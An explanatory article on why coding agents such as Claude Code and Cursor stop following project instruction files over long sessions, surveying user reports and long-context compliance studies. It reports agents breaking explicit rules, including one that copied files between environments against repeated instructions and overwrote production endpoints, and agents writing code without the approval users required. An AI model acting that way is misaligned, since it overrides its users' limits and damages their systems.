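# Neglect of project instruction files by coding agents in long sessions

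## What are instruction files, and what do users report about them?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code for a user over many steps. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, works from the terminal; Cursor is a code editor with its own agent. In both, the model keeps no memory between steps. A program called the harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the commands the model generates, and adds the results to the text for the next step. This text is the context. Developers measure it in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The most a model can take is its context window, which in Claude Code is 200,000 or a million tokens.

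An instruction file is a text file of standing rules for a project, such as which package manager the team uses or which folder the agent must leave alone. A new session starts without these rules in context, so the harness loads the file for the model and users don't have to repeat them each time. Claude Code has CLAUDE.md, Cursor has its own rule files, and AGENTS.md is an open format that several agents read.

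Many users report that the agent follows the rules in its instruction file at first and stops as the session grows. Either the rule is missing from the context, because the harness never loaded it or later removed it, or the rule is there word for word and the model doesn't follow it. A user who sees the agent use npm when the file specifies pnpm usually cannot tell which happened.

### How the files reach the model

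Suppose a project keeps this CLAUDE.md in its top folder:

```
# Shop backend
- Use pnpm, never npm.
- Run `pnpm test` before committing.
- API handlers live in src/api/handlers/.
```

When a developer starts Claude Code in that folder, the harness looks for CLAUDE.md there and in every folder above, and joins the files it finds, starting with the outermost folder. It adds their contents as a user message after the system prompt, which holds Anthropic's own instructions to the model. Anthropic's documentation, which sets out this arrangement, describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". Nothing in the software therefore stops the agent from running npm, and the line about pnpm affects the next command only if the model acts on it. For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic directs users to hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before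 a tool call, whatever the model decides.

As the session goes on, the file stays near the start of the context window while code, command output and conversation are added after it. If the window fills, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Claude Code then rereads the top-level file from disk.

Some instruction files load late or not at all. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only once the agent opens a file in that subfolder, and a path-scoped rule loads only when the agent touches a file that matches the rule's pattern. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly only since version 2.1.277, and by default it does so only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. If a team keeps different rules in the two files, the rules in AGENTS.md therefore don't load by default. Anthropic recommends running `/context`, which lists the files that loaded at launch.

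Cursor's arrangement is similar. Cooperative Computing Lab's *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* explains that AGENTS.md now replaces the older format, a single .cursorrules file, and that larger projects split their guidance into smaller files under .cursor/rules. A rule there can apply always, only to certain files, or only when the agent judges it relevant. Neither product guarantees enforcement. Answering the user droslean in *The agent is ignoring the Rules*, a Cursor employee called rules "strong guidance injected into the model prompt, not fail-closed runtime guards".

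*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity, as they stood on 16 October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both. The median set of instructions was 818 words long, and one in ten exceeded 3,010. Of the sets, 98.2% contained at least one rule. In the average repository, rules made up 52.6% of the statements, and the rest were descriptions of the project and pointers to commands. Vague directives were rare, at 3.5%. Anthropic lists vagueness as one reason Claude may not follow a file, but it cannot be the reason very often in these projects. Language models did the labelling. Their agreement with the human reviewer was a decent 82–83% on what counts as a rule and what as a description, but only 43–50% on topics, so the census is a better guide to how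 many rules there are than to what they are about.

### The complaints

Cursor's public forum has the most reports that can be dated, because its bug form has a field for the version. In August 2025 a user of version 1.4.5 started the thread *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, and then found similar behaviour with GPT-5 and Grok Code. In *Cursor ignores project rules*, about version 2.0.43 (built on 30 October 2025), the user observed that the agent seemed to follow rules in new chats but forgot them "after a few messages". *Cursorrules getting ignored* concerns version 2.3.41, built in January 2026. The rule told the agent to explain its plan, wait for approval and only then write code. The agent did this "for awhile", but later began to write code without asking.

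Users report the same problem on Reddit. PulseAugur's *Cursor IDE AI struggles with context drift, user offers cloud solution* reproduces the opening of a May 2026 post on r/cursor, whose writer puts the breakdown "around prompt 15 or 20" of a deep refactor, when the agent suddenly rewrites working files unrelated to the task. The writer was also offering a tool to fix this, which is a reason for some caution. In *Gemini Pro 3.1 forgets a lot*, a developer using Google's model with a GEMINI.md and a folder of rules asks how to make them "stick".

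Claude Code users have filed complaints about this in the tool's GitHub issue tracker. *I Wrote 200 Lines of Rules for Claude Code* (DavidAI311, March 2026) lists several by title. In issue 6120, a user complains that the tool ignores "most (if not all)" of the instructions in CLAUDE.md, and in issue 18660, that Claude reads the instructions but does not reliably follow them. Issue 668 is a simpler version of the same complaint. According to the title of issue 15443, Claude ignores instructions it claims to understand. BeyondIT's *The Only CLAUDE.md Post Worth Reading Before You Write Another Rule* describes the incident behind that issue. A developer had told the agent three times not to copy files between environments, and the agent acknowledged the rule, then copied the files anyway and overwrote production endpoints. In a later report, issue 37857, reposted in *claude code repeatedly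 ignores explicit claudemd instruction*, Claude recites the rules verbatim on request but does not follow them. If a model can recite a rule, the rule is in its context, so in these last two cases the rule seems to have been present but not followed.

Other reports are harder to classify because the instruction appeared in both the conversation and the instruction file. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) describes a long refactoring session in which the developer and Claude agreed early on to use one style of asynchronous code throughout. After compaction, Claude added that convention to the project's CLAUDE.md, then broke it in the final batch of files. A summary can lose a convention agreed in conversation, but Claude had just written this one to the file.

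Some complaints concern new sessions. A BeyondIT writer had a rule against npm, but Claude ran `npm install` in response to the first prompt of a clean session. The same thing happened in another clean session after the writer reworded the rule. mcp.directory's *Keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from lying to your agent* quotes a Reddit thread with 97 comments about the opposite problem, in which a team's agent obeys rules that went out of date months ago.

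### What Cursor's staff say

Cursor's employees have answered many of these threads with conflicting explanations. In the October 2025 thread, they replied that models are not deterministic and may ignore rules even though they process them. In *AI assistant ignores .cursorrules file requirements*, which concerns version 2.1.50, built in December 2025, they replied that Cursor sends rules "only once at the start of the conversation" and that the rules drop out when the context overflows. In January, they similarly replied that adding code and files makes the context overflow, and the model "forgets". By April and May 2026, they were telling users that the rules had been in the context all along, and that the model follows them less well in long chats.

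The difference matters because Cursor's engineers can repair a harness that drops the rules by putting them back, but this may do little if the rules are still there and have lost their effect. A model has no memory between steps, so "sent once" can only mean that the rules appear once in the history and remain visible until the harness trims that part. Cursor may have worked this way in late 2025 and changed later, since staff say that version 3.0 altered how rules reach the model. But none of the replies includes a record of what Cursor sent, and some may be guesses by support staff. Overflow also doesn't explain every case, since staff concede in *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules* that agents sometimes ignore the file "even when the file is small".

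### One thread, three explanations

The forum thread *CRITICAL* shows how hard the diagnosis is even for a careful user, who claimed in the title that rules "do not survive context compression events". The user was running Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor had just forced an upgrade from version 2.3.41 to 3.0.13, a build from 7 April 2026. The user first blamed compression, Cursor's form of compaction, and wrote that an agent given strict rules and a task longer than 200,000 tokens "has no clue" about the rules after compression. A staff member replied that compression does not remove rules, because they are in the system prompt and a block of user information, neither of which Cursor summarizes, but that the model "can follow rules worse" once a summary has replaced the chat history.

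The author then changed the diagnosis and blamed version 3.0, saying that Opus 4.6 had worked without trouble every day that week and began disobeying rules in every chat as soon as the update arrived. The author also pasted the agent's own list of five failures. It had tried to use a banned tool, deleted unrelated lines from a file, reversed a default that the user had asked for, chosen function names that were too short, and stated something as fact without checking it. Two of these are weaker evidence than they look. The reversed default broke a request made in the chat, not a standing rule, and the naming rule's example is a twelve-word function name, which is unlike nearly all the code that models are trained on. Still, staff now agreed that the problem might be broader than compression, and that the way the new version prompted the model with rules needed work.

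The last issue was the wording around the rules. When asked to look at its own context, Claude found the rules under a description calling them rules "that you should follow if appropriate", inside a section of things it "should consider". The user suspected that this wording turned orders into suggestions, and asked when Cursor had last changed it. Cursor staff called the observation valuable and said the wording can affect how strictly the model follows the rules, but declined to share details of the prompt.

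If compression is the cause, violations should appear after the summary, with few before it. If the upgrade or the wording is the cause, they should appear from the first message. The wording can explain a change between versions only if version 2.3.41 was worded differently, and staff did not say whether it was. Nobody ran the same task on both versions, or on one version with the description altered. The upgrade may have made the problem worse, but it did not create it, because the agent in the January thread stopped asking for approval on version 2.3.41, which the author remembered as working.

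### The note around CLAUDE.md

The same question of wording applies to Claude Code, but users can check it by recording what Claude Code sends. Kyle (2025), in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a post for the company HumanLayer, put a logging proxy between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. The harness sends CLAUDE.md inside a system reminder, with a note that this context "may or may not be relevant to your tasks" and that the model should not respond to it unless it is highly relevant. *Claude Code Demystified* reports a similar wrapper in a separate trace. Kyle guesses that users fill the file with one-off fixes, and that Anthropic got better results by letting the model skip the ones that do not apply.

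Claude Code also introduces the file with a sentence telling the model that these instructions override its default behaviour and that it must follow them exactly. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the system prompt from early 2026, counts CLAUDE.md among the "durable instructions" by which a user can approve risky actions in advance. The model is therefore told to follow the file exactly, while the note allows it to disregard the file. Kyle concludes that the note makes Claude ignore the file, but doesn't compare sessions with and without the note. It is also hard to see how the note alone could make an agent get worse over a session, since it is there from the first message. Perhaps a model applies the note more freely once the work has drifted away from what the file covers, which would be worth testing.

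It is unclear whether current versions still add the note. Nahas, in *Your CLAUDE.md Instructions Are Being Ignored*, treats it as current and cites GitHub issue 22309, which BeyondIT described in 2026 as still open. But Claude Code's prompts change quickly. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, an unofficial list extracted from the released software, had more than 500 separate pieces of prompt text for version 2.1.186 in June 2026. A month later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's documentation from October confirms that CLAUDE.md still arrives as a user message and does not mention a note. None of the traces postdates the July cut, so findings from 2025 may not apply to current versions. Zechner (2025)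 built a tool that records every request Claude Code makes, and a website that shows what any two versions add to the first message, so users can check for the note themselves.

### What the reports cannot show

Forum threads and issues don't show how often agents neglect instruction files, because people post when a rule fails, not when the agent follows it. The figures people cite are impressions. NineTwoThree relays one Cursor user's estimate that rules work 20–25% of the time, and another estimate, from issue 668, that half of all tokens go to asking Claude again to follow its instructions.

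Most reports also do not establish whether the file had loaded. In *Cursor Agent Mode Ignores .cursorrules*, Ned C described tests in which the agent followed the file zero times out of nine, and had concluded that agent mode ignores it. Ned C withdrew that conclusion after hearing from Cursor support and testing further. Cursor loads both .cursorrules and rules in its newer format, but the test project contained both, and the newer rules take precedence where the two conflict.

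A report that an agent stopped following a rule also needs to show that the agent had followed it earlier in the same session. When droslean complained, the Cursor employee asked which model it was, how full the context was, whether Cursor had summarized it, and whether the failure came on the first response or after thirty exchanges. The answer was that it happened in all chats, with every model tried, which if true points away from session length as the cause.

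Many users ask the agent why it disobeyed. Droslean's thread contains many of the replies, such as "I have no excuse", and DavidAI311 had Claude write a confession. Staff warned in the October 2025 thread that a model asked whether it followed a rule may simply say no, apologize and promise to do better. Such an apology is generated text, which may be accurate but is not a log of what happened.

### Rules that agents always follow, and rules they never do

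A study of finished work avoids some of these problems. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had made in 268 repositories, and matched each commit to the instruction file in force at the time. They used one language model to pick out the instructions that could be checked from the changed files, and a second to write a small script to check each instruction. This left 2,053 instructions that had a usable script and applied to at least one commit.

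Average compliance, meaning the share of occasions on which a rule applied and the agent followed it, was 59.8%. Of the instructions, 54.4% were followed in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Small samples explain part of this pattern, since the median instruction had three applicable commits and a quarter had just one. But among instructions with five or more, 86.2% were still followed either every time or never. Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code, and 51.2% for Codex.

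Few rules have a mixed record, although many would if agents mostly followed rules early in a session and dropped them later. Instead, some rules seem to work in a given project and others don't, regardless of how long the session has run. Conflicting instructions could be one cause. In its July post, Anthropic reported that in transcripts of its own staff's use, the system prompt, skills and user requests contradicted one another, for instance over whether to write comments. A project rule overridden by a conflicting instruction could fail from the first message.

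The split is probably less sharp than it appears in the figures. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was requiring the exact file name or value that the instruction gave as an example. Such a script fails every commit, even when the agent follows the instruction. Other scripts pass a commit when they find nothing to check. The first error pushes a rule's pass rate towards 0%, and the second pushes it towards 100%.

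The study also has no session records, so it cannot show whether a commit came ten minutes or five hours into the work. It leaves out rules about process, such as "run the linter", because following them leaves no trace in the files. Commits also cannot show whether an agent followed the rule in the January thread, to explain first and wait for approval.

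## Do language models follow instructions less well when the input is long?

Experiments can isolate the effect of input length by keeping the task the same and changing only the length. Most of these experiments test whether a model can find a fact in a long text, and a few newer ones test whether it follows a standing rule.

### Finding a fact in a long text

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain the answer, so models couldn't identify the right passage by topic alone. The team varied the answer passage's position in the list and measured accuracy over 2,655 questions.

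With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, the model got 56.1%, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. The effect of position varied between models, and Claude-1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was.

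Position is a poor guide to how well a model will use an instruction file, which stays near the start of the context. The U-shaped curve predicts good results there, but it came from inputs of only about 3,000 tokens, and its shape changed in later tests. In *HELMET* (2024), with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text, and often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a small model that largely overcame its weakness with information in the middle after training on questions with answers anywhere in the text. The effect of position therefore seems to depend on how a developer trained the model.

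### Chroma's experiments

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gave a name to the wider problem of models becoming less reliable as their input gets longer. Longer tests are often harder too, so Chroma tried to keep the difficulty fixed and change only the input length. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3.

In most of the experiments, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and then asked models about it. Chroma wrote eight versions of the sentence for each collection, some closer to the question's wording than others. On short inputs, the better models found even the versions with the least similar wording. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar versions than for the closer ones. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 experiment. The result on wording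 could matter for project rules, since "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/" has few words in common with a request to add a refund endpoint.

Chroma also planted distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one.

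Models found a sentence more easily when its topic differed from that of the essays around it, but when the sentence was placed in research papers, its topic hardly mattered. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order. Chroma has no explanation for this.

For a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because models given the short version also don't have to find the relevant parts.

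In the last experiment, models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word throughout, except for a single different word. All the models got worse as the sequence grew, and Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. Because the output grows with the input, a longer sequence also gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

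Chroma benefits commercially from evidence that long inputs do harm, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model can work from a shorter input. But it published its code, so others can check the results. A bigger problem today is that newer models have superseded the ones it tested.

### Million-token windows in 2026

Google has offered a million-token context window since February 2024. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both added one to their main models by March 2026. A common test for such windows is OpenAI's eight-needle test, in which a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one.

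In the spring, the scores near a million tokens varied widely. CodingFleet, a vendor, lists 74.0% for GPT-5.5, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 76%. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100.0% and Sol 91.5%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, thought OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting problems of long inputs. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra.

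Scores on other tasks still fall as the input gets longer. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace links through a large network. Agentpedia gives Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos 5 on this test as 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Longer inputs in GraphWalks contain larger networks, so part of the drop comes from a harder problem, as Chroma had already pointed out. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points and one model lost nothing. Looking up a specified passage in half a million tokens is therefore close to solved for the best model, but many others get worse well before that length.

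### Finding a rule and applying it

All of these tests end with a request that specifies what the model should look for. In a coding session, nobody asks the agent which package manager the project uses just before it installs a library. The agent has to apply the rule unprompted at every step where it's relevant, while working on something else. A model could score 100% on retrieval and still run npm in a project that requires a different package manager, much like the model in issue 37857 that recited its rules and broke them.

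In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models that break a standing rule can still state it. A simulated user set one rule, such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points", then asked ordinary questions without repeating it. When an answer broke the rule, they asked the model to state the rule in a copy of the same conversation. Seven models from 2026 gave 875 answers, of which 79 broke the rule, and in 70 of those cases the model could still state it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures.

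Scores hardly declined as conversations got longer. The average was 90.9% at turn 3 (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and 90.0% at turn 12. In a follow-up without Gemini, the other six models scored 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 were miscounts within the answer, which are failed attempts to follow the rule rather than neglect of it. The paper's tables disagree about GPT-5.4-mini, giving it 98.4% overall but no more than 96.0% in any category, so the exact scores may not be reliable.

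Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, did find a clear decline. They ran 50-turn conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ten open-weight models, using rules that people had given chatbots in real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns." Between turn 1 and turn 50, accuracy fell by 26% on average with one rule in place from the start, and by 38% with three. Gemini did best, and its accuracy with a single rule fell by no more than 12%. These results may differ from Zhu and Yuan's partly because Canaverde and colleagues excluded rules that models tend to follow without being told. Many of the models they tested are also fairly small.

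*SEQUOR* included conversations in which the user replaced the rule every ten turns, and each time accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. The drop in accuracy between replacements seems to come from how far back the rule is, or from what the model has written since. However, the researchers cut the oldest turns whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so in some cases the rule may no longer have been in the input. That is a less likely explanation for Gemini, since Google's models have long had very large windows.

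### Requirements and prohibitions

Of these experiments, the one in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) is the closest to a coding session. A commission constraint is a rule to do something, and an omission constraint is a rule not to. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, a model with tools for reading files, running commands and searching logs helps debug a web application. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules and acknowledge them. The work continues until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a script checks it against every rule.

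Three rules are requirements: begin with "STATUS:", end with an audit mark, and include the incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Gamage kept a record for each rule in four of the models. These are the percentages of summaries without bullet points, with 30 trials behind nearly every figure:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
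|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral included the incident number in every summary at every depth and met the other two requirements at least 93% of the time. Gemma's compliance did not decline at all, and nobody knows why.

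The title overstates the results, though. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it kept the bans on the first person and on "however" at least 90% of the time. Qwen kept every prohibition except the one on bullet points at least 90% of the time. The rule it broke most at turn 5 was a requirement to add an audit mark, which it followed in 47% of summaries at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Most of the evidence that compliance with prohibitions declines therefore comes from the bullet-point rule. The policy file words that rule as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", which is partly a requirement. A request for a detailed incident summary is also likely to elicit bullet points. Perhaps compliance declines for rules that go against a strong habit, whether a developer words them as prohibitions or requirements.

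For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a summary broke any rule. Without added tools, Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one rule in 3% of trials at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25, and Claude 3 Haiku went from 23% to 70%. GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so a user could wrongly blame its failures on a long session.

The rules were also delivered differently from a CLAUDE.md. The paper's abstract describes system-prompt instructions, but the system prompt in its appendix contains none of the eight rules. The model got them only from a file it opened at turn 2. A model may give more weight to a CLAUDE.md, which is in its context from the start, than to a file it opens during the session.

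### Is the model's attention diluted?

Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and within each of its attention units the weights add up to 1. If the rule has a relevance score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the rule's share is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every added token increases the denominator, so the rule's share of the attention weight shrinks by an amount that depends on the tokens' scores. If *e*ˢ is 1 for the rule, adding ten thousand irrelevant tokens at 0.00001 each leaves it with 91% of the weight. Adding two rival statements at 1 each would instead leave it with 33%.

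Token counts appear to fit Gamage's account. Across 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, and adding the number of turns did not improve the prediction. Some trials gave the model 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, without adding turns, which made it possible to separate the two. In Mistral, the extra descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them.

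A third version of the trials suggests that length alone doesn't explain the decline. Gamage replaced the cloud-management tools with padding that had the same structure and slightly more text but described only neutral monitoring probes. If length were the only cause, the padding would have had the same effect as the real tool descriptions, but it produced 38% of their effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage didn't run this control on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the three models that showed the gap between requirements and prohibitions, so the cause of their decline remains unknown. Gamage also didn't measure attention, which commercial services don't expose.

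Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five small open models on inputs that each hide a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and end by asking for the code. When the statement was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still answered at least 96% of questions correctly. When statements of the same form replaced that filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. Across the five models, on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the amount of attention left on the true statement explained 35–58% of the variation in how badly a model did, while length explained 2–8%.

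Dilution therefore looks real, but it comes from text that competes with the fact. The result is a correlation in models of up to 3 billion parameters that were looking up a single number, so it may not apply to an agent with a CLAUDE.md. If it does, a README full of npm commands could make the agent much more likely to break the rule "Use pnpm, never npm", while thousands of lines of build output would have little effect.

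An agent's own earlier responses can also weaken the effect of its instructions. According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents pay less attention to the system prompt as the context grows and tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier responses. Such copying would explain much of what Gamage saw, since once a few replies contain the incident number or bullet points, the model has examples to copy. Gamage objects that copying should have kept compliance high from turn 5, which did not happen in Nemotron. But a model can also copy an omission, and one that leaves out the audit mark in its first replies may well keep omitting it, as Qwen did.

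Gamage acknowledges that the study cannot separate copying from dilution, and proposes an experiment that could. A researcher would take a conversation at turn 25, rewrite the model's earlier replies so they all obey the rules, and ask for the summary again. If the bullet points disappear, the model had been copying its earlier replies, but if they still appear, something else in the long context is the cause.

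## Do coding agents drop rules as a session goes on?

The models Gamage tested read their rules from an ordinary file during the work. An agent that loads a CLAUDE.md at the start may behave differently, and its behaviour may change again after compaction. Before compaction, the rules from that file are still in the agent's context, even when it breaks them.

### One rule, checked in 16,050 functions

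In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each session had one of five tasks in a web project, such as adding a sign-in system or refactoring the sidebar. Where there was a CLAUDE.md, it required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. This rule is too simple for a model to misunderstand. A script looked for the comment in 16,050 functions and found it in none of the 1,669 that came from sessions with no instruction file.

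McMillan wanted to know whether the layout of the instruction files affects compliance, and varied four features of it:

| What varied | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with an AGENTS.md, or with an AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
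| Conflicting rule in AGENTS.md: absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four had a detectable effect. For length and conflict, there is positive evidence that the effect is absent or very small. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 10 times more probable if length has no effect than if it has one. For conflict, the ratio was about 19. Both ratios depend on how large an effect one expects beforehand, but they stayed above 4 under every assumption McMillan tried.

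The experiment detected no effect of a rule's position or the number of files, but it could rule out only differences larger than about six percentage points. It is also a weak test of the U-shaped curve, because moving a rule within a 250-line file hardly changes its place in the whole context.

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because it says longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's result on length does not support that advice, but the added lines were ordinary project guidance and the study checked only one rule, so agents could still follow a file with hundreds of demanding rules less well. The result on conflict is more surprising. The agent added the marker just as often when the AGENTS.md directly forbade it with the instruction "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies". This makes conflicting files a less likely explanation for neglected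 rules than they seemed, although McMillan warns that a contradiction worded more like the original rule might have an effect.

In all these conditions, the agent left the marker out of roughly a third of the functions or more. These were new sessions, with the rule in the agent's context and no user to distract it. Explicitly acknowledging the rule helped only a little. In the 112 main sessions where the agent did so, it still left the marker out of 28% of the functions.

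### The decline within a session

The largest effect McMillan found was one the experiment was not designed to test. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average, an odds ratio of 0.944. Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance, so a 5.6% fall in the odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points. If compliance starts at 70%, the odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Ten functions later they are

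$$2.33 \times 0.944^{10} = 2.33 \times 0.562 = 1.31$$

and odds of 1.31 correspond to a probability of 1.31/2.31, or 57%. After twenty functions the odds are 0.74 and the probability is 42%.

The decline was less steady than this calculation suggests. The odds fell by 17% per function on the analytics dashboard and by 4.5% on the sidebar. The sign-in system showed no overall decline because compliance dropped early and then recovered. The other two tasks involved only one or two functions each, too few to show a trend.

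Compliance also depended on the kind of file. In the dashboard's component files, which hold the reusable parts of a page, the agent marked 98% of the first three functions, 66% of the fourth to fifteenth and 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third. In files for whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. McMillan found that later functions differed from earlier ones in size and in their place within the file. An agent that marked main functions but skipped small helpers would appear to lose track of the rule if it tended to write the helpers last. McMillan did not test this, so the cause of the decline is unknown.

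Among the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the median position of the first omission was the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of the functions after that. An agent that had lost the rule would not do this unless it was copying the marker from its own earlier code, since no agent wrote the marker without the instruction file. Users who complain that the agent "forgot" a rule may similarly be noticing the first lapse by an agent that follows the rule on and off.

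McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs a replication designed to test it. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the main analysis covered more than 11,000 functions and there were also declines with Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. The more serious doubt is that the number of functions written may not cause the decline, but only accompany a change in the kind of code the agent is writing.

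These figures also suggest another way to read the commits that Voria and colleagues studied, where agents followed most instructions either every time or never. McMillan's figures for each task imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks contained an omission, although the agent marked about 62% of the functions in them. A script that passes a commit only if every function complies would fail nearly all of that work, so it would look as if the agent never followed the rule. Some of the instructions that agents seemed to ignore completely in Voria and colleagues' study may be ones they followed most of the time.

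McMillan's sessions also differ from the ones users complain about in that each consisted of a single prompt, after which the agent worked alone until it finished. The median session took 14 turns (steps by the agent), and the longest took 81. No user corrected the agent, changed the plan or made a new request partway through. The experiment shows that compliance can decline within one piece of work, but it can't show what happens over several hours of conversation.

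### A test on newer agents

For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran tests in October with newer models than McMillan used. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each worked through three-step tasks in small repositories with a 278-word rules file. Before starting, Dhuri registered the prediction that the agents would add more rule violations per 100 lines of code in the third step than in the first.

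The result was inconclusive. Violations rose by 2.18 per 100 lines, with a 95% interval of −0.08 to 4.96, which just includes zero. A simpler method gave an interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which would have supported the prediction, but Dhuri had committed to the first method in advance.

Neither interval means much, because the "violations" were flags from an automatic checker, and those checked by hand were all false alarms. Dhuri read all 31 flags on the finished code without knowing which came from agents with the rules file. Agents without the file produced no real violations of these kinds either. The checker looked for faults such as unsafe database queries, which these agents avoid anyway, so the file added no compliance that could later fade. The rise also came from few cases, since 43 of the 51 task sequences had no difference between the first and third steps.

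The agents had no memory across the three steps, so each step began with a fresh context and a newly loaded rules file. Even with a perfect checker, the study could have measured only whether agents do worse on the later parts of a task, not whether they do worse as the context fills. Dhuri also planned to restate the rules at each step for agents whose flags increased, but never ran that part.

A better test would copy real long sessions at several points and give the agent the same small task at each point. *ContextEcho* (2026) does this with 57 sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, including points before and after compaction. But it measures changes in the model's persona, such as its tone as an assistant, not whether the model follows project rules.

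### What compaction removes

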